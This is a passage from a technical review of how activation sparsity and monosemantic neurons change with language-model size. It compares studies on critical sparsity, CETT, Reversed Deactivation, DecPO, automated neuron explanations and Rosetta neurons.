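| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 11,008 | 71.2% | 59.8% | 3,200 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18,944 | 61.0% | 60.0% | 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 13,824 | 71.7% | 69.4% | 3,900 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 27,648 | 65.7% | 68.8% | 9,500 |

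Critical sparsity rises steadily with size in Gemma and Llama, although much less in Llama. As in T5, the largest Gemma model tolerates the loss of a larger share of its neurons than the smallest, but still needs more neurons in total.

Critical sparsity changes irregularly with size in the base Qwen models. It rises by 21 points between 1.5B and 3B, falls by 10 at 7B, rises at 14B and falls again at 32B. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that uneven changes in depth and width may be partly responsible, and Qwen2.5 7B does have fewer, much wider layers than the 3B model. But the instruction-tuned versions have the same shapes, and their critical sparsity rises almost smoothly with size. Most of the difference comes from the 3B model, whose critical sparsity is 11 points lower after tuning. Part of the irregularity is therefore probably noise or an effect of training. Instruction tuning also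 raised the critical sparsity of Gemma 3 27B by 10 points, nearly as much as the gain from 4B to 12B in the base Gemma models.

A separate measurement did not involve removing anything. Take the activations of one layer on a batch of n tokens as a matrix with n rows and d columns, one for each neuron. Its singular values σ_k describe how strongly the activations vary along different directions. Dividing each by their sum gives proportions q_k, and the *effective rank* is the exponential of their entropy:

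effective rank = exp( −Σ_k q_k ln q_k )

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, while two whose strengths are in proportions of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The effective rank divided by the number of neurons fell as model size increased in both Gemma and Llama. Szatkowski and colleagues interpret this as greater redundancy in larger models.

A lower effective rank relative to the number of neurons is only limited evidence that larger models activate a smaller share of their neurons. The rank of the activation matrix cannot exceed the number of tokens in the batch, which the paper does not report. With 2,000 tokens, the ratio of rank to neurons could be at most 29% for Gemma 3 1B and 9% for Gemma 3 27B, so it would decline even if nothing else differed. Effective rank also stays the same if the activations are rotated, so it measures redundancy in a layer and cannot show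 whether individual neurons are inactive.

### Models of matched shape

Luo and colleagues controlled more of the conditions. They trained models with about 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 billion parameters, once with ReLU and once with SiLU. They kept the models' shape nearly constant, with a width-to-depth ratio (the dimension of the residual stream divided by the number of layers) between 48 and 56.

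They judged each neuron by its effect on the layer's output. Neuron i adds a vector n_i to that output, and the neurons whose vectors are shorter than some threshold form a set D of weak contributors. Leaving these neurons out causes an error that they call CETT, for "cumulative errors of tail truncation":

CETT = ‖ Σ_{i in D} n_i ‖ / ‖ Σ_{all i} n_i ‖

They set the same CETT for every layer and searched for the threshold in each layer that produced it. Then they adjusted the CETT until the model's perplexity on held-out text was 1% higher than with all neurons active. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a 1% rise adds about 0.01 to the loss. The metric, *CETT-PPL-1%*, is the sparsity at that point, meaning the share of neurons in D. It differs from a count of zeros even for ReLU models. In the 0.8B one, 61% fewer neurons counted as active under this metric than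 under a zero threshold.

The active share changed during training, in opposite directions for the two functions. With ReLU it fell as the model saw more text, and with SiLU it rose. Luo and colleagues fitted a curve to each model, where D now stands for the number of training tokens in billions:

ReLU: active share = exp(−cD^α + b) + A₀

SiLU: active share = A₀ − c/D^α

Both curves level off at A₀, the active share that the model would reach with unlimited data. The main comparison across sizes uses these limits.

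| Parameters | Limit with ReLU | Limit with SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1B | 6.1% | 40.9% |
| 0.2B | 6.7% | 39.0% |
| 0.4B | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| 0.8B | 7.2% | 38.3% |
| 1.2B | 7.8% | 38.2% |
| 2.4B | 6.5% | not trained |

From 0.1B to 1.2B parameters, the limit fell by 2.7 percentage points with SiLU, mostly between the two smallest models. With ReLU, it rose by 1.7 points, a relative increase of more than a quarter, and the rise looks quite regular. But the 2.4B ReLU model, which Luo and colleagues trained later on nearly 800 billion tokens, has a limit of 6.48%, which reverses most of that rise. They conclude that the limit depends only weakly on size.

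Other factors mattered more. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised the limit by at least 30 points at every size. Among nine 0.1B ReLU models with different width-to-depth ratios, the limit rose linearly as the models became wider and shallower, up to a ratio of about 114, then fluctuated around 8%. Changing the shape at a fixed size therefore had about as much effect as making a ReLU model twelve times larger.

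To explain why size mattered so little, they compared how often neurons fire. The distribution of firing rates was similar at every size, except in the first and last layers, and most of 71,549 individual tokens activated a similar share of neurons in each model. From this they assume that neurons also specialise in a similar way at every size. That would explain their other finding that small models approach their limits sooner. There are far more ways to divide a larger number of neurons into groups of a fixed relative size (28 ways to choose 2 neurons from 8, but 1,820 ways to choose 4 from 16), so a larger model would take longer to settle. But firing rates are weak evidence for the assumption, because a neuron that fires on 5% of tokens because they are French has the same rate as one that fires on 5% of tokens for no discernible reason.

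### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The amount of training is one candidate. A limit describes a model after unlimited training, while a released model has had a particular finite amount. The fitted curves also give the active share at finite amounts of data, and the comparison changes with the amount chosen:

| Training data | ReLU, 0.1B to 1.2B | SiLU, 0.1B to 1.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 6.1% to 7.8% | 40.9% to 38.2% |
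| 100 billion tokens for each model | 6.7% to 9.2% | 39.8% to 37.6% |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 9.3% to 9.7% | 33.6% to 35.7% |

With SiLU, the larger model is sparser if both have seen the same text, but denser if the text grows in proportion to the model. (The last row relies on the curve for the 0.1B model at only 2 billion tokens, where the fit is probably least reliable.) Training data can evidently reverse a small trend, but it is less likely to explain the 24-point rise in Gemma, which is several times larger than any difference in the table.

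Differences in depth and training data, rather than size itself, may explain why larger models were sparser in another study. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU models with an added L1 penalty, a term in the loss that grows with the absolute size of the activations. The average number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 in the 0.5B model to 24 in the 2B model, and they conclude that larger models support more sparsity. Both models have 5,632 neurons in every layer, but the 2B model has 38 layers instead of 8, which lowers its width-to-depth ratio from 256 to 54, and it was trained on about 42 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. According to Luo and colleagues, greater relative depth and more data each make ReLU models sparser.

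Model shape does not explain the Gemma result in the same way. From the 1B to the 27B model, the width-to-depth ratio rises from 44 to 87 and critical sparsity also rises, whereas in the experiments on 0.1B models a higher ratio was associated with more active neurons. In Qwen, critical sparsity drops between 3B and 7B, where the ratio rises sharply, but it also drops between 14B and 32B, where the ratio falls.

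Differences between training recipes make comparisons across research groups even less reliable. Cetin and colleagues' 1.5B ReLU model had an average of 911 active neurons per layer, or 16%, when trained without the L1 penalty. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports 94.8% zeros for another ReLU model of the same nominal size, which leaves about 5% active, roughly a third of the share in the first model. *BitSparse* (2026) found 82% zeros in a 162-million-parameter model and 93% in an 8-billion-parameter model, both with squared ReLU. The larger model also replaces some of its attention layers with another kind of layer, so size is one of several possible reasons for the gap.

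The difference in size range is a more promising explanation. The largest SiLU model that Luo and colleagues trained has 1.2 billion parameters, and most of the increase in sparsity among released models occurs above that size. Where the ranges overlap, the results differ less. Critical sparsity rises by 4 points between Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, and the SiLU limits also move slightly towards greater sparsity. A trend that is weak below 1 billion parameters and strong above it would fit both sets of results, although there is no sign of it in the 2.4B ReLU model.

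The choice of measure could also produce the disagreement. Perplexity responds to every change in the model's predicted probabilities, but benchmark accuracy changes only when the model's top-ranked answer does. If a larger model gives the correct answer a much higher probability than the alternatives, its outputs can change more before accuracy falls. Critical sparsity might therefore rise with size simply because the benchmarks are easier for larger models. Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity varied considerably between tasks and tended to be higher where accuracy was higher. When Luo and colleagues let perplexity rise by 5% instead of 1%, average scores fell by only 0.5 points on commonsense tasks but by 2.2 points on reading comprehension. A limit based on commonsense accuracy would thus have allowed much higher sparsity than one based on perplexity.

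Both groups also measure which neurons a model can do without, which is different from measuring which neurons are inactive. If two neurons have the same function, a model may be able to do without one of them even when both are active. Critical sparsity could therefore rise because more neurons duplicate each other, with no change in how many respond to a token.

### How to separate the explanations

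A first step that takes little compute would be to apply both measures to the same models. The Pythia family suits this test because its models share their training data and some also match in shape. Pythia 1B and 6.9B both have a width-to-depth ratio of 128, and Pythia 70M and 1.4B have a ratio of 85. If critical sparsity rose between 1B and 6.9B but CETT-PPL-1% did not, the choice of measure would explain much of the conflict. If both rose, the earlier experiments probably stopped at too small a size. If neither rose, the trend in Gemma more likely comes from how its developers trained it.

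Pythia uses GELU throughout, so a full answer would require new models. Researchers would have to train ReLU and SiLU versions from 0.1 billion to at least 10 billion parameters, change depth and width separately, and repeat each run with several random seeds. They would then compare sizes at matched numbers of tokens throughout training. Dravid and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their study of selective neurons. Their models all saw about 2 million tokens per training step, so they could match models by step and refit the relationship with size as training progressed. The relationship settled after roughly 50 billion tokens, which suggests that comparisons made much earlier in training may be misleading.

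### A stable active share and sparser features

In the eight-neuron example, features became sparser while the active share stayed the same, so a constant share in real models would not contradict the probing results on Pythia. It would not support them either, because features could also become more spread out while the share stayed constant. Suppose that 7% of neurons are active on each token in a layer of 2,000 and in a layer of 16,000, which makes 140 active neurons in the small layer and 1,120 in the large one. If 28 features are present in the small layer and each activates five neurons of its own, they account for all 140. The 1,120 active neurons in the large layer could represent 1,120 features with one neuron each, which would make features five times sparser, or the same 28 features with 40 neurons each, which would make them eight times more spread out.

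Two layers can have similar activation sparsity but use their neurons very differently, as in the main model that Wild and Anderson trained. Its first layer activated 4.1% of its neurons per token and its last layer 3.0%. But over a batch of 8,192 tokens, the first layer used only 13.3% of its neurons, while the last used 95.6%. Among the neurons that fired at least once in a passage of 512 tokens, the median neuron fired on 13.5% of the tokens in the first layer and on 0.6% in the last. The first layer reuses a small group of neurons, while the last layer switches between many neurons that each fire rarely. A neuron that fires on about one token in seven cannot be a detector for a rare feature, though rare firing does not prove that a neuron represents a recognisable feature.

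## The view that single-feature neurons matter less as models grow

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, interpret the Pythia results in almost the opposite way. They hypothesise that a decline in monosemantic neurons is a key reason larger models perform better. On their account, a small network has too few neurons to break a hard problem into reusable parts, so it memorises particular questions and their answers in single neurons. They compare the small network to a pupil who has memorised the solutions to ten integrals, and a large network to an adult who knows how to integrate. If they are right, discouraging monosemantic neurons during training should improve a network of any size.

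A "decline" could mean that larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons, that such neurons make up a smaller fraction of the total, or that each one has less effect on the output. Any of these can happen without the others. If 1% of the neurons in Pythia 70M and 0.1% of those in Pythia 6.9B were monosemantic, the fraction would be ten times smaller in the larger model, but the number would be about four times larger (524 compared with 123). Removing a neuron that responds only to French could also harm the model's performance a great deal or hardly at all.

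Wang and colleagues cite Gurnee and colleagues, among others, for the claim that monosemantic neurons become rarer as models grow. But one pattern in that study is that some dedicated neurons appear only above a certain model size, which points towards more such neurons. An ablation result fits the hypothesis better.

### Removing the French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues fixed a French neuron at zero on every token and measured the change in the model's loss. The loss on French text rose by an average of 8% in Pythia 70M, but by only 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B. Wang and colleagues ran the experiment on the 70M, 1B and 6.9B models, found that the loss rose less in the larger ones, and took this as a hint that monosemanticity declines with scale.

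In their results, however, the loss rose substantially only on French, and they describe the ablated neurons as typically monosemantic. The experiment therefore shows that each neuron has less effect, but it doesn't show that the neurons are less selective and gives no evidence about how many there are.

The smaller effect is also roughly what dilution would produce:

Fall in effect: 8% / 0.2% = 40

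Growth in neurons: 524,288 / 12,288 ≈ 43

The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons (524,288 versus 12,288), so if every neuron contributed equally to performance on French, each would matter about 43 times less. The French neuron contributes far more than an average one, but its effect is also about 40 times smaller in the larger model (0.002 versus 0.08).

The close match is partly luck. Because of rounding, 0.2% could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%, so the effect could have fallen 30-fold to 57-fold. The percentages are also relative to different baseline losses. If the loss on French were 4.0 in the small model and 2.5 in the large one, the absolute increases would be 0.32 and 0.005, a 64-fold difference. Dividing by all the neurons in the model is only one way to adjust for size. Layers in the 6.9B model are eight times as wide as in the 70M model, so if the effect is spread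 only across neurons in the same layer, dilution explains an 8-fold fall and leaves a further 5-fold fall unexplained. The calculation shows that a much smaller effect per neuron is compatible with no change in selectivity, but it can't show that French neurons kept their relative importance.

Redundancy could explain the rest. Suppose the larger model has 40 neurons that respond only to French, and later layers add up their outputs. Removing one would have a fortieth of the effect of removing them all. The effect could be smaller still if the remaining 39 give later layers a clear enough signal. A sparse probe can easily miss this redundancy, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, because once it has selected one French neuron, a second with the same information adds little to its accuracy. Larger models may also be better at using attention to identify the language from earlier words.

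Ablating neurons in groups would help separate these possibilities. If the neurons' contributions add up, removing the 40 best French neurons from the 6.9B model should raise its loss by about 8%. If the neurons are redundant, the loss should barely change at first and then rise steeply as more are removed. If removing every French neuron that repeated probing can find still leaves the loss low, then French neurons do matter less in the larger model.

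### A score that needs no labels

To discourage monosemantic neurons during training, Wang and colleagues needed a way to recognise them without labelled data. Their Monosemantic Scale gives a score to each activation z of a neuron:

φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here z̄ is the mean of the neuron's previous activations and S² is their variance, so φ is the square of an activation's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. They reason that a monosemantic neuron's activation stays near its mean most of the time and moves far from it when the neuron's feature appears. The score takes little computation because it requires only a running mean and variance for each neuron.

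What it measures most directly is rarity. Take a neuron whose activation is 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so when it fires,

φ = (1 − p)² / [p(1 − p)] = (1 − p) / p

If French makes up a tenth of the text, a neuron that fires only on French scores 9. A neuron that fires on both dice and poetry, each of which makes up 1% of the text, scores 49. The polysemantic neuron scores higher because it fires less often, so suppressing high-scoring activations means suppressing rare ones, whatever the neuron represents.

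### Training against monosemantic neurons

The obvious way to suppress an activation, replacing it with the neuron's mean, can backfire. Wang and colleagues give the example of a neuron for cats, with a mean of 1 and an activation of 7 on a picture of a cat. Replacing the 7 with a constant 1 forces later layers to get information about the cat from elsewhere, but no gradient reaches the earlier layers, so the neuron itself does not change. Subtracting a constant 6 also gives 1, but lets the gradient through. If later layers would reduce the loss with a higher value, say 2, the update provides it by raising the neuron's own activation from 7 to 8.

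Their solution, Reversed Deactivation, flips the sign of z and passes on −z + 8, which also equals 1 when z is 7. To raise that value to 2, the update has to lower z to 6. The neuron becomes less responsive to cats, and later layers learn to rely on it less.

They tested the method on BERT, an early language model; Swin-Transformer, an image classifier; and ConvGRU, which forecasts rainfall from radar images. One version suppressed only the highest-scoring activation in each batch. A tuned version used the best of 25 combinations of how many neurons to suppress and how strongly to suppress them.

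| Model and measure | Original | One neuron | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average on the GLUE language benchmark | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Swin-Transformer, 28M parameters, accuracy | 80.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| Swin-Transformer, 50M parameters, accuracy | 83.2 | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| Swin-Transformer, 88M parameters, accuracy | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| ConvGRU, mean absolute error (lower is better) | 1003.41 | 1003.25 | 998.81 |

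The gains are small. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.02 for language, 0.07 for images and 0.06 for rainfall, but they compared the original models with the tuned version, which benefited from the search. The BERT baseline comes from the original BERT paper rather than a new run, so ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of the difference.

It is also unclear how much monosemanticity the method removed. In the 88-million-parameter image model, a single training update with Reversed Deactivation lowered the scores of the targeted neurons by an average of 0.013%, compared with 0.003% for an ordinary update. Wang and colleagues attribute the tiny change to a very low learning rate. Even a large, well-measured gain would show only that suppressing such activations helps a model of a given size, not that larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons.

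### Sampling neurons at random

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) addressed that question more directly in *Learning Towards Emergence*, using Pythia models of six sizes from 70M to 6.9B parameters. They first checked the score against neurons that sparse probes had identified as monosemantic. These neurons scored much higher on text with their feature than on other text, and higher than randomly chosen neurons scored on their best feature. The score therefore responds to monosemantic neurons, but this check can't rule out that rarely active polysemantic neurons also score high.

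Next they drew 1,000 neurons at random from each model and found the feature (a particular language, for example) on which each neuron had the highest average score. They compared the neuron's scores on that feature with its scores on all inputs, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and runs from 0 to 1. The gap is much larger for a neuron that responds only to French than for one that responds equally to every language. As the models grew, the statistic fell for natural languages, programming languages and document sources.

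This is better evidence for a decline than the ablation because it covers ordinary neurons instead of the best one for a feature. But a random sample estimates a fraction rather than a count. In the earlier example, the number of monosemantic neurons rises from 123 to 524, but a sample of 1,000 neurons would contain about ten of them in the small model and one in the large model. The average would fall even though the number had quadrupled. Dravid and colleagues report this combination for the selective neurons they studied.

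The choice of features is another limitation. The three datasets cover a few dozen broad categories, so a neuron that fires only on chess notation looks unselective because chess is not among them. If larger models devote more neurons to narrow features, the statistic could fall even as the neurons become more selective. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the results depend heavily on the feature datasets and were most consistent for natural languages.

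Wang and colleagues replaced Reversed Deactivation with a penalty to suppress monosemantic neurons during pretraining. Reversed Deactivation relies on the neuron's activation already being useful to later layers, which is often untrue early in training. The penalty is the logarithm of (z − z̄)², applied to the highest-scoring 2% of activations. They chose 2% because it gave the lowest "false killing rate", the share of suppressed activations that occur on inputs without the neuron's main feature. That rate was higher in larger models, which they interpret as further evidence of polysemanticity, though this result depends on the same few categories.

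They trained Pythia 70M, 410M and 2.8B with this penalty for a tenth of the usual number of steps and tested them on three question-answering benchmarks. Without examples in the prompt, the penalty raised average accuracy by about one percentage point at each size. Going from the 70M to the 410M model without the penalty raised accuracy by more than five points. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, matched the penalty at 410M and did worse at the other two sizes.

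Individual results are hard to distinguish from noise. The largest gain at 2.8B was on SciQ, a set of science questions, where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 81.5%. SciQ has 1,000 test questions, so the standard error of each score is about 1.3 points. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

Another problem is that the penalty acted on the output of each transformer block, which is the residual stream, and not on the neurons of a feed-forward layer. The paper gives 5,242,880 "neurons" per layer for Pythia 2.8B, which is 2,048 token positions times the stream's 2,560 coordinates. In the 2024 experiments on BERT, the suppression step came after attention layers. Since the architecture gives individual stream coordinates no special meaning, a gain from suppressing them is weak evidence about monosemantic neurons.

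### The case for encouraging monosemanticity

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) dispute both the claim that neurons become less monosemantic as models grow and the advice to suppress monosemantic neurons. To test the first claim, they used Gurnee and colleagues' tentative signature of superposition, large input weights with negative biases, and treated a weaker signature as a sign of greater monosemanticity. By this measure, Pythia 410M is more monosemantic than Pythia 6.9B, as the hypothesis predicts, but Pythia 1B is less monosemantic than Pythia 1.4B. The GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters are also more monosemantic than the one with 355 million, while GPT-Neo 2.7B is less monosemantic than all three.

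Yan and colleagues conclude that there is no clear relationship with size. That describes these numbers fairly, but the comparisons are weak evidence for or against a relationship. GPT-Neo comes from another developer and had different training data, a problem they warn about when comparing models. The two mid-sized Pythia models have equally wide layers and differ mainly in depth.

Yan and colleagues also argue from changes within a single model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the preferred one. In three GPT-2 models, DPO made the early layers more monosemantic by the weight measure, but the later layers less so. Llama models have no bias terms, so for these the researchers instead measured decorrelation, which is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's activations on different inputs. DPO increased decorrelation too. They then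 added a term rewarding decorrelation to the training objective and called the method DecPO.

GPT-3.5 judged whether the outputs met the criteria for each task. On a toxicity dataset, the share that did was higher with DecPO than with DPO alone:

| Model | DPO | DPO with L1 penalty | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 56% | 58% | 57% |

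DecPO also beat DPO on the other two datasets, which tested sycophancy and the reframing of negative thoughts. The gain for Llama 3 averaged 3.8 points across all three datasets.

These improvements are larger than those in either paper on suppression, but decorrelation is a poor measure of monosemanticity. Suppose one input produces activations of (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Each neuron responds to one input, and the cosine similarity is 0. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Now both neurons respond to both inputs, but the similarity is still 0. Decorrelation measures how far apart a layer's responses to different inputs are, which doesn't depend on whether features line up with neurons.

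This makes the apparent contradiction between the two groups less puzzling. One group improved models by suppressing rare, extreme activations, and the other by making the responses to different inputs less alike. Both methods could help by regularising training without much changing the number of monosemantic neurons.

### Automated explanations

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) provides earlier evidence that neurons become harder to interpret as models grow. The OpenAI group gave GPT-4 the passages on which a neuron fired most strongly and had it write a short explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a neuron with one easily described feature should score close to 1.

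Most neurons in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model studied in most detail, scored poorly. In their review, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that the method's scores fell sharply as models grew. Scores also fell from earlier to later layers. OpenAI suggested that this might be why the method worked poorly on larger models, in a summary with the same title as the original paper.

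A low score can mean that a neuron is polysemantic, or that its feature is too subtle for a short description or for GPT-4 to recognise. Scores improved slowly when a more capable model wrote the explanations. Bills and colleagues also found that combinations of neurons could be much easier to explain. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the average neuron scored 0.147, whereas directions they had optimised for a high score averaged 0.718. Some of what looked inexplicable in single neurons could therefore be explained in another basis, although the comparison favours the directions because they were optimised for the score.

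Even high-scoring explanations were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL explanations on text that should or should not activate each neuron, and by intervening on the neurons. The explanations with the highest confidence still had high error rates, and there was little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role described. The decline in scores with model size therefore shows that one 2023 method worked less well on larger models, but it doesn't show how many neurons are monosemantic.

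Later evidence from other kinds of model does not settle whether size makes single-feature neurons matter less. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested how well people could understand individual units in nine image models and found no effect of model size or dataset size. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models separate human-understandable concepts more cleanly and learn them more reliably. This shows that concepts need not become harder to separate as models grow. But Guide Labs designed those models to be interpretable, so the result does not show what happens to the neurons of an ordinary language model.

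## The view that neurons divide into two populations as models grow

Wang and colleagues found that a randomly chosen neuron is less selective in a larger Pythia model, while the earlier probing study found that some features have a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Both findings can be true if, as Dravid and colleagues argue, neurons separate into two populations as models grow. Neurons that recur in independently trained models become more numerous and more selective, while the remaining neurons multiply faster and stay unselective. Dravid and colleagues call this the Neuron Polarization Effect.

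### Finding the same neuron in two models

The recurring neurons are called Rosetta neurons, a term from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which looked for units shared by different image models. Dravid and colleagues find them in language models by running about 10 million tokens of text from the Pile through two models and comparing every neuron in one with every neuron in the other.

Models from different families divide text into different tokens, so the positions first have to be aligned. Suppose one model splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and another splits it into "un", "happi" and "ness". The boundaries they share give two spans, "un" and "happiness". For the second span, the method averages the second model's activations on "happi" and "ness". Each neuron then has one value per span, and the similarity of neurons u and v is the Pearson correlation of those values over all T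 spans:

sim(u, v) = (1/T) Σ_t [(u_t − ū)/σ_u] · [(v_t − v̄)/σ_v]

Two neurons in different models match if each is the other's nearest neighbour, meaning the neuron in the other model with which it correlates most strongly. A neuron can therefore have only one partner. If a French neuron and a French-verb neuron in one model both correlate best with the same French neuron in the other, at most one of them has a match. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so two weakly correlated neurons can still match if neither has a better candidate.

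Chance alone could produce many such matches. In an n-by-n table of independent random numbers, each entry has a probability of 1/(2n − 1) of being the largest in both its row and its column. The table has n² entries, so about n/2 of them would be mutual matches, enough to include half of all neurons. The method is credible only if real networks produce far fewer matches by chance.

When Dravid and colleagues applied the matching procedure to untrained networks with random weights, they found few matches and no systematic increase with size. They also shuffled the text positions of one model in each pair of trained models, so that the procedure compared its activations with the other model's activations on unrelated text. This left only about 20 to 100 matches per pair, again with no systematic trend. Shuffling is a good control because it preserves how often each neuron fires and how neurons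 within a model correlate with one another. (Those correlations are probably why chance matches are so rare, since a few neurons can end up as the nearest neighbour of nearly all the others.) Most matches in the main experiment must therefore come from shared responses to the text.

### A rising count and a falling share

The main experiment paired models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, such as Pythia 6.9B with OPT 6.7B. The models ranged from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. For each combination of families, Dravid and colleagues fitted a power law relating the number of Rosetta neurons R to the average number of neurons N in the matched models:

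R = cN^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the number of Rosetta neurons by 1.4 to 1.6, and their share of all neurons falls by 19% to 29%.

The fits were close (R² around 0.99), but each curve has only three to six points, and a smooth increase over three points will look like a power law almost regardless of its true shape. The agreement between curves is more persuasive. Exponents stayed in the same range when a neuron had to match in three families instead of two. They also stayed sublinear (below 1) under a looser rule that accepted neurons among each other's k nearest neighbours, although this rule produced more matches.

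Larger models often differ from smaller ones in their training as well as their size. To separate the two, Dravid and colleagues matched pairs of Pythia models that had the same size and training recipe but different random seeds. All of them had seen the same amount of text, about 300 billion tokens by the end of training. These are the final counts, with the shares worked out from them:

| Model | Total neurons | Rosetta neurons | Share |
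|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the total number of neurons rises 32-fold and the number of Rosetta neurons tenfold. The fitted exponent is 0.68. All the models were trained on the same tokens, so the amount of data cannot explain the trend, at least up to 410 million parameters.

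Earlier in training, after 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens), the exponent was 1.11, so the *share* of Rosetta neurons tended to rise with model size. The exponent fell to 0.83 at 10,000 steps and stayed at 0.68 to 0.69 from 25,000 steps onwards. The 410M model had 9,770 Rosetta neurons at 1,000 steps, nearly twice as many as at the end of training. It seems unlikely that the barely trained model had twice as many cleanly represented features as the finished one. The procedure was probably also matching neurons with simple, overlapping responses at that stage, so a mutual match alone doesn't prove that a feature is cleanly represented.

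### Stricter definitions of a match

Wes Gurnee, who led the Pythia probing study, had already looked for recurring neurons using a stricter test. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of each model, trained from different random seeds. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another copy. They then subtracted the highest correlation found after a random, approximate rotation of each layer's activations. The rotation removes whatever is special about the neuron axes. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the other four copies, was above 0.5.

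By this definition, 4.16% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 small and 1.23% in GPT-2 medium. The share falls with size, as it does for Rosetta neurons, but the count also falls, from about 1,530 of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small to 1,253 of the 98,304 in GPT-2 medium.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-2 small may be unusual. Pythia 160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small, yet only 1.26% of them were universal, so changing family at the same size made as much difference as changing size within GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues treated the effect of scale as an open question. Still, the result calls for caution about the claim that recurring neurons become more numerous as models grow, which rests on a rule with no minimum correlation. The strict test identified only about a quarter as many recurring neurons in GPT-2 medium as mutual matching identified in Pythia 410M, which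 has the same number of neurons. Many Rosetta pairs may therefore be only moderately similar.

The share of universal neurons also depends heavily on the correlation threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied a similar test to GPT-2 small late in training and found that 11.3% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. Repeating the Rosetta counts at every model size with several thresholds would show whether the exponent changes too.

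### Why the count might grow more slowly than the model

Dravid and colleagues attribute the power law to competition between features for a limited supply of clean neurons. They measure how cleanly a model represents feature r with an isolation score, s_r, which is the variance that r accounts for in the neuron most dedicated to it, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. A score of 3 means that r accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance, and a score of 0 means that no neuron is dedicated to r.

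They make four main assumptions:

- A model with N neurons represents more than N features, and the number of features grows at least in proportion to N.
- If features are ranked by how much they help to reduce the model's loss, the importance of the feature at rank r is w_r = Cr^(−β), with β greater than 1.
- Isolating a feature has a value of w_r log(1 + s_r), so there are diminishing returns. Raising s_r from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10.
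- The scores of all features can add up to at most κN, where κ is a constant. Twice as many neurons provide twice as much isolation to distribute.

The logarithm and the budget both come from a simplified picture in which each neuron is a noisy, linear mixture of features. The logarithm is the standard measure of how much information a noisy reading gives about a Gaussian signal, and the budget follows from a limit on the total variance of the activations.

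The model's problem is then to choose the scores that

maximise Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN and s_r ≥ 0.

In the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be equally valuable for every feature that has any. Otherwise, moving some of it from one feature to another would help. The value of a little extra is the derivative of w_r log(1 + s_r), so for some constant λ,

w_r / (1 + s_r) = λ

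Let r₀ be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. There the equation gives λ = Cr₀^(−β), and substituting this back gives the score of every other feature:

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and s_r = 0 beyond it.

The size of the budget determines r₀. Replacing the sum of the scores with an integral from 1 to r₀ gives

κN = (r₀^β − βr₀)/(β − 1) + 1

For large models the term r₀^β dominates, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

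A feature produces a Rosetta neuron if its score exceeds a threshold τ. Dravid and colleagues require τ to be greater than 1, so the feature accounts for more than half of its neuron's variance and no two features can correspond to the same neuron. Solving s_r = τ for r shows that features qualify up to rank r₀(1 + τ)^(−1/β). The number of Rosetta neurons therefore also grows as N^(1/β), slower than N because β is greater than 1.

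The connection with matching requires the further assumption that two models rank features similarly but mix the leftover features in unrelated ways. If both models isolate a feature with score s, the correlation between their two neurons is s/(1 + s), or 0.75 for a score of 3. Poorly isolated features give low correlations because most of each neuron's activity comes from a mixture of leftover features specific to its model.

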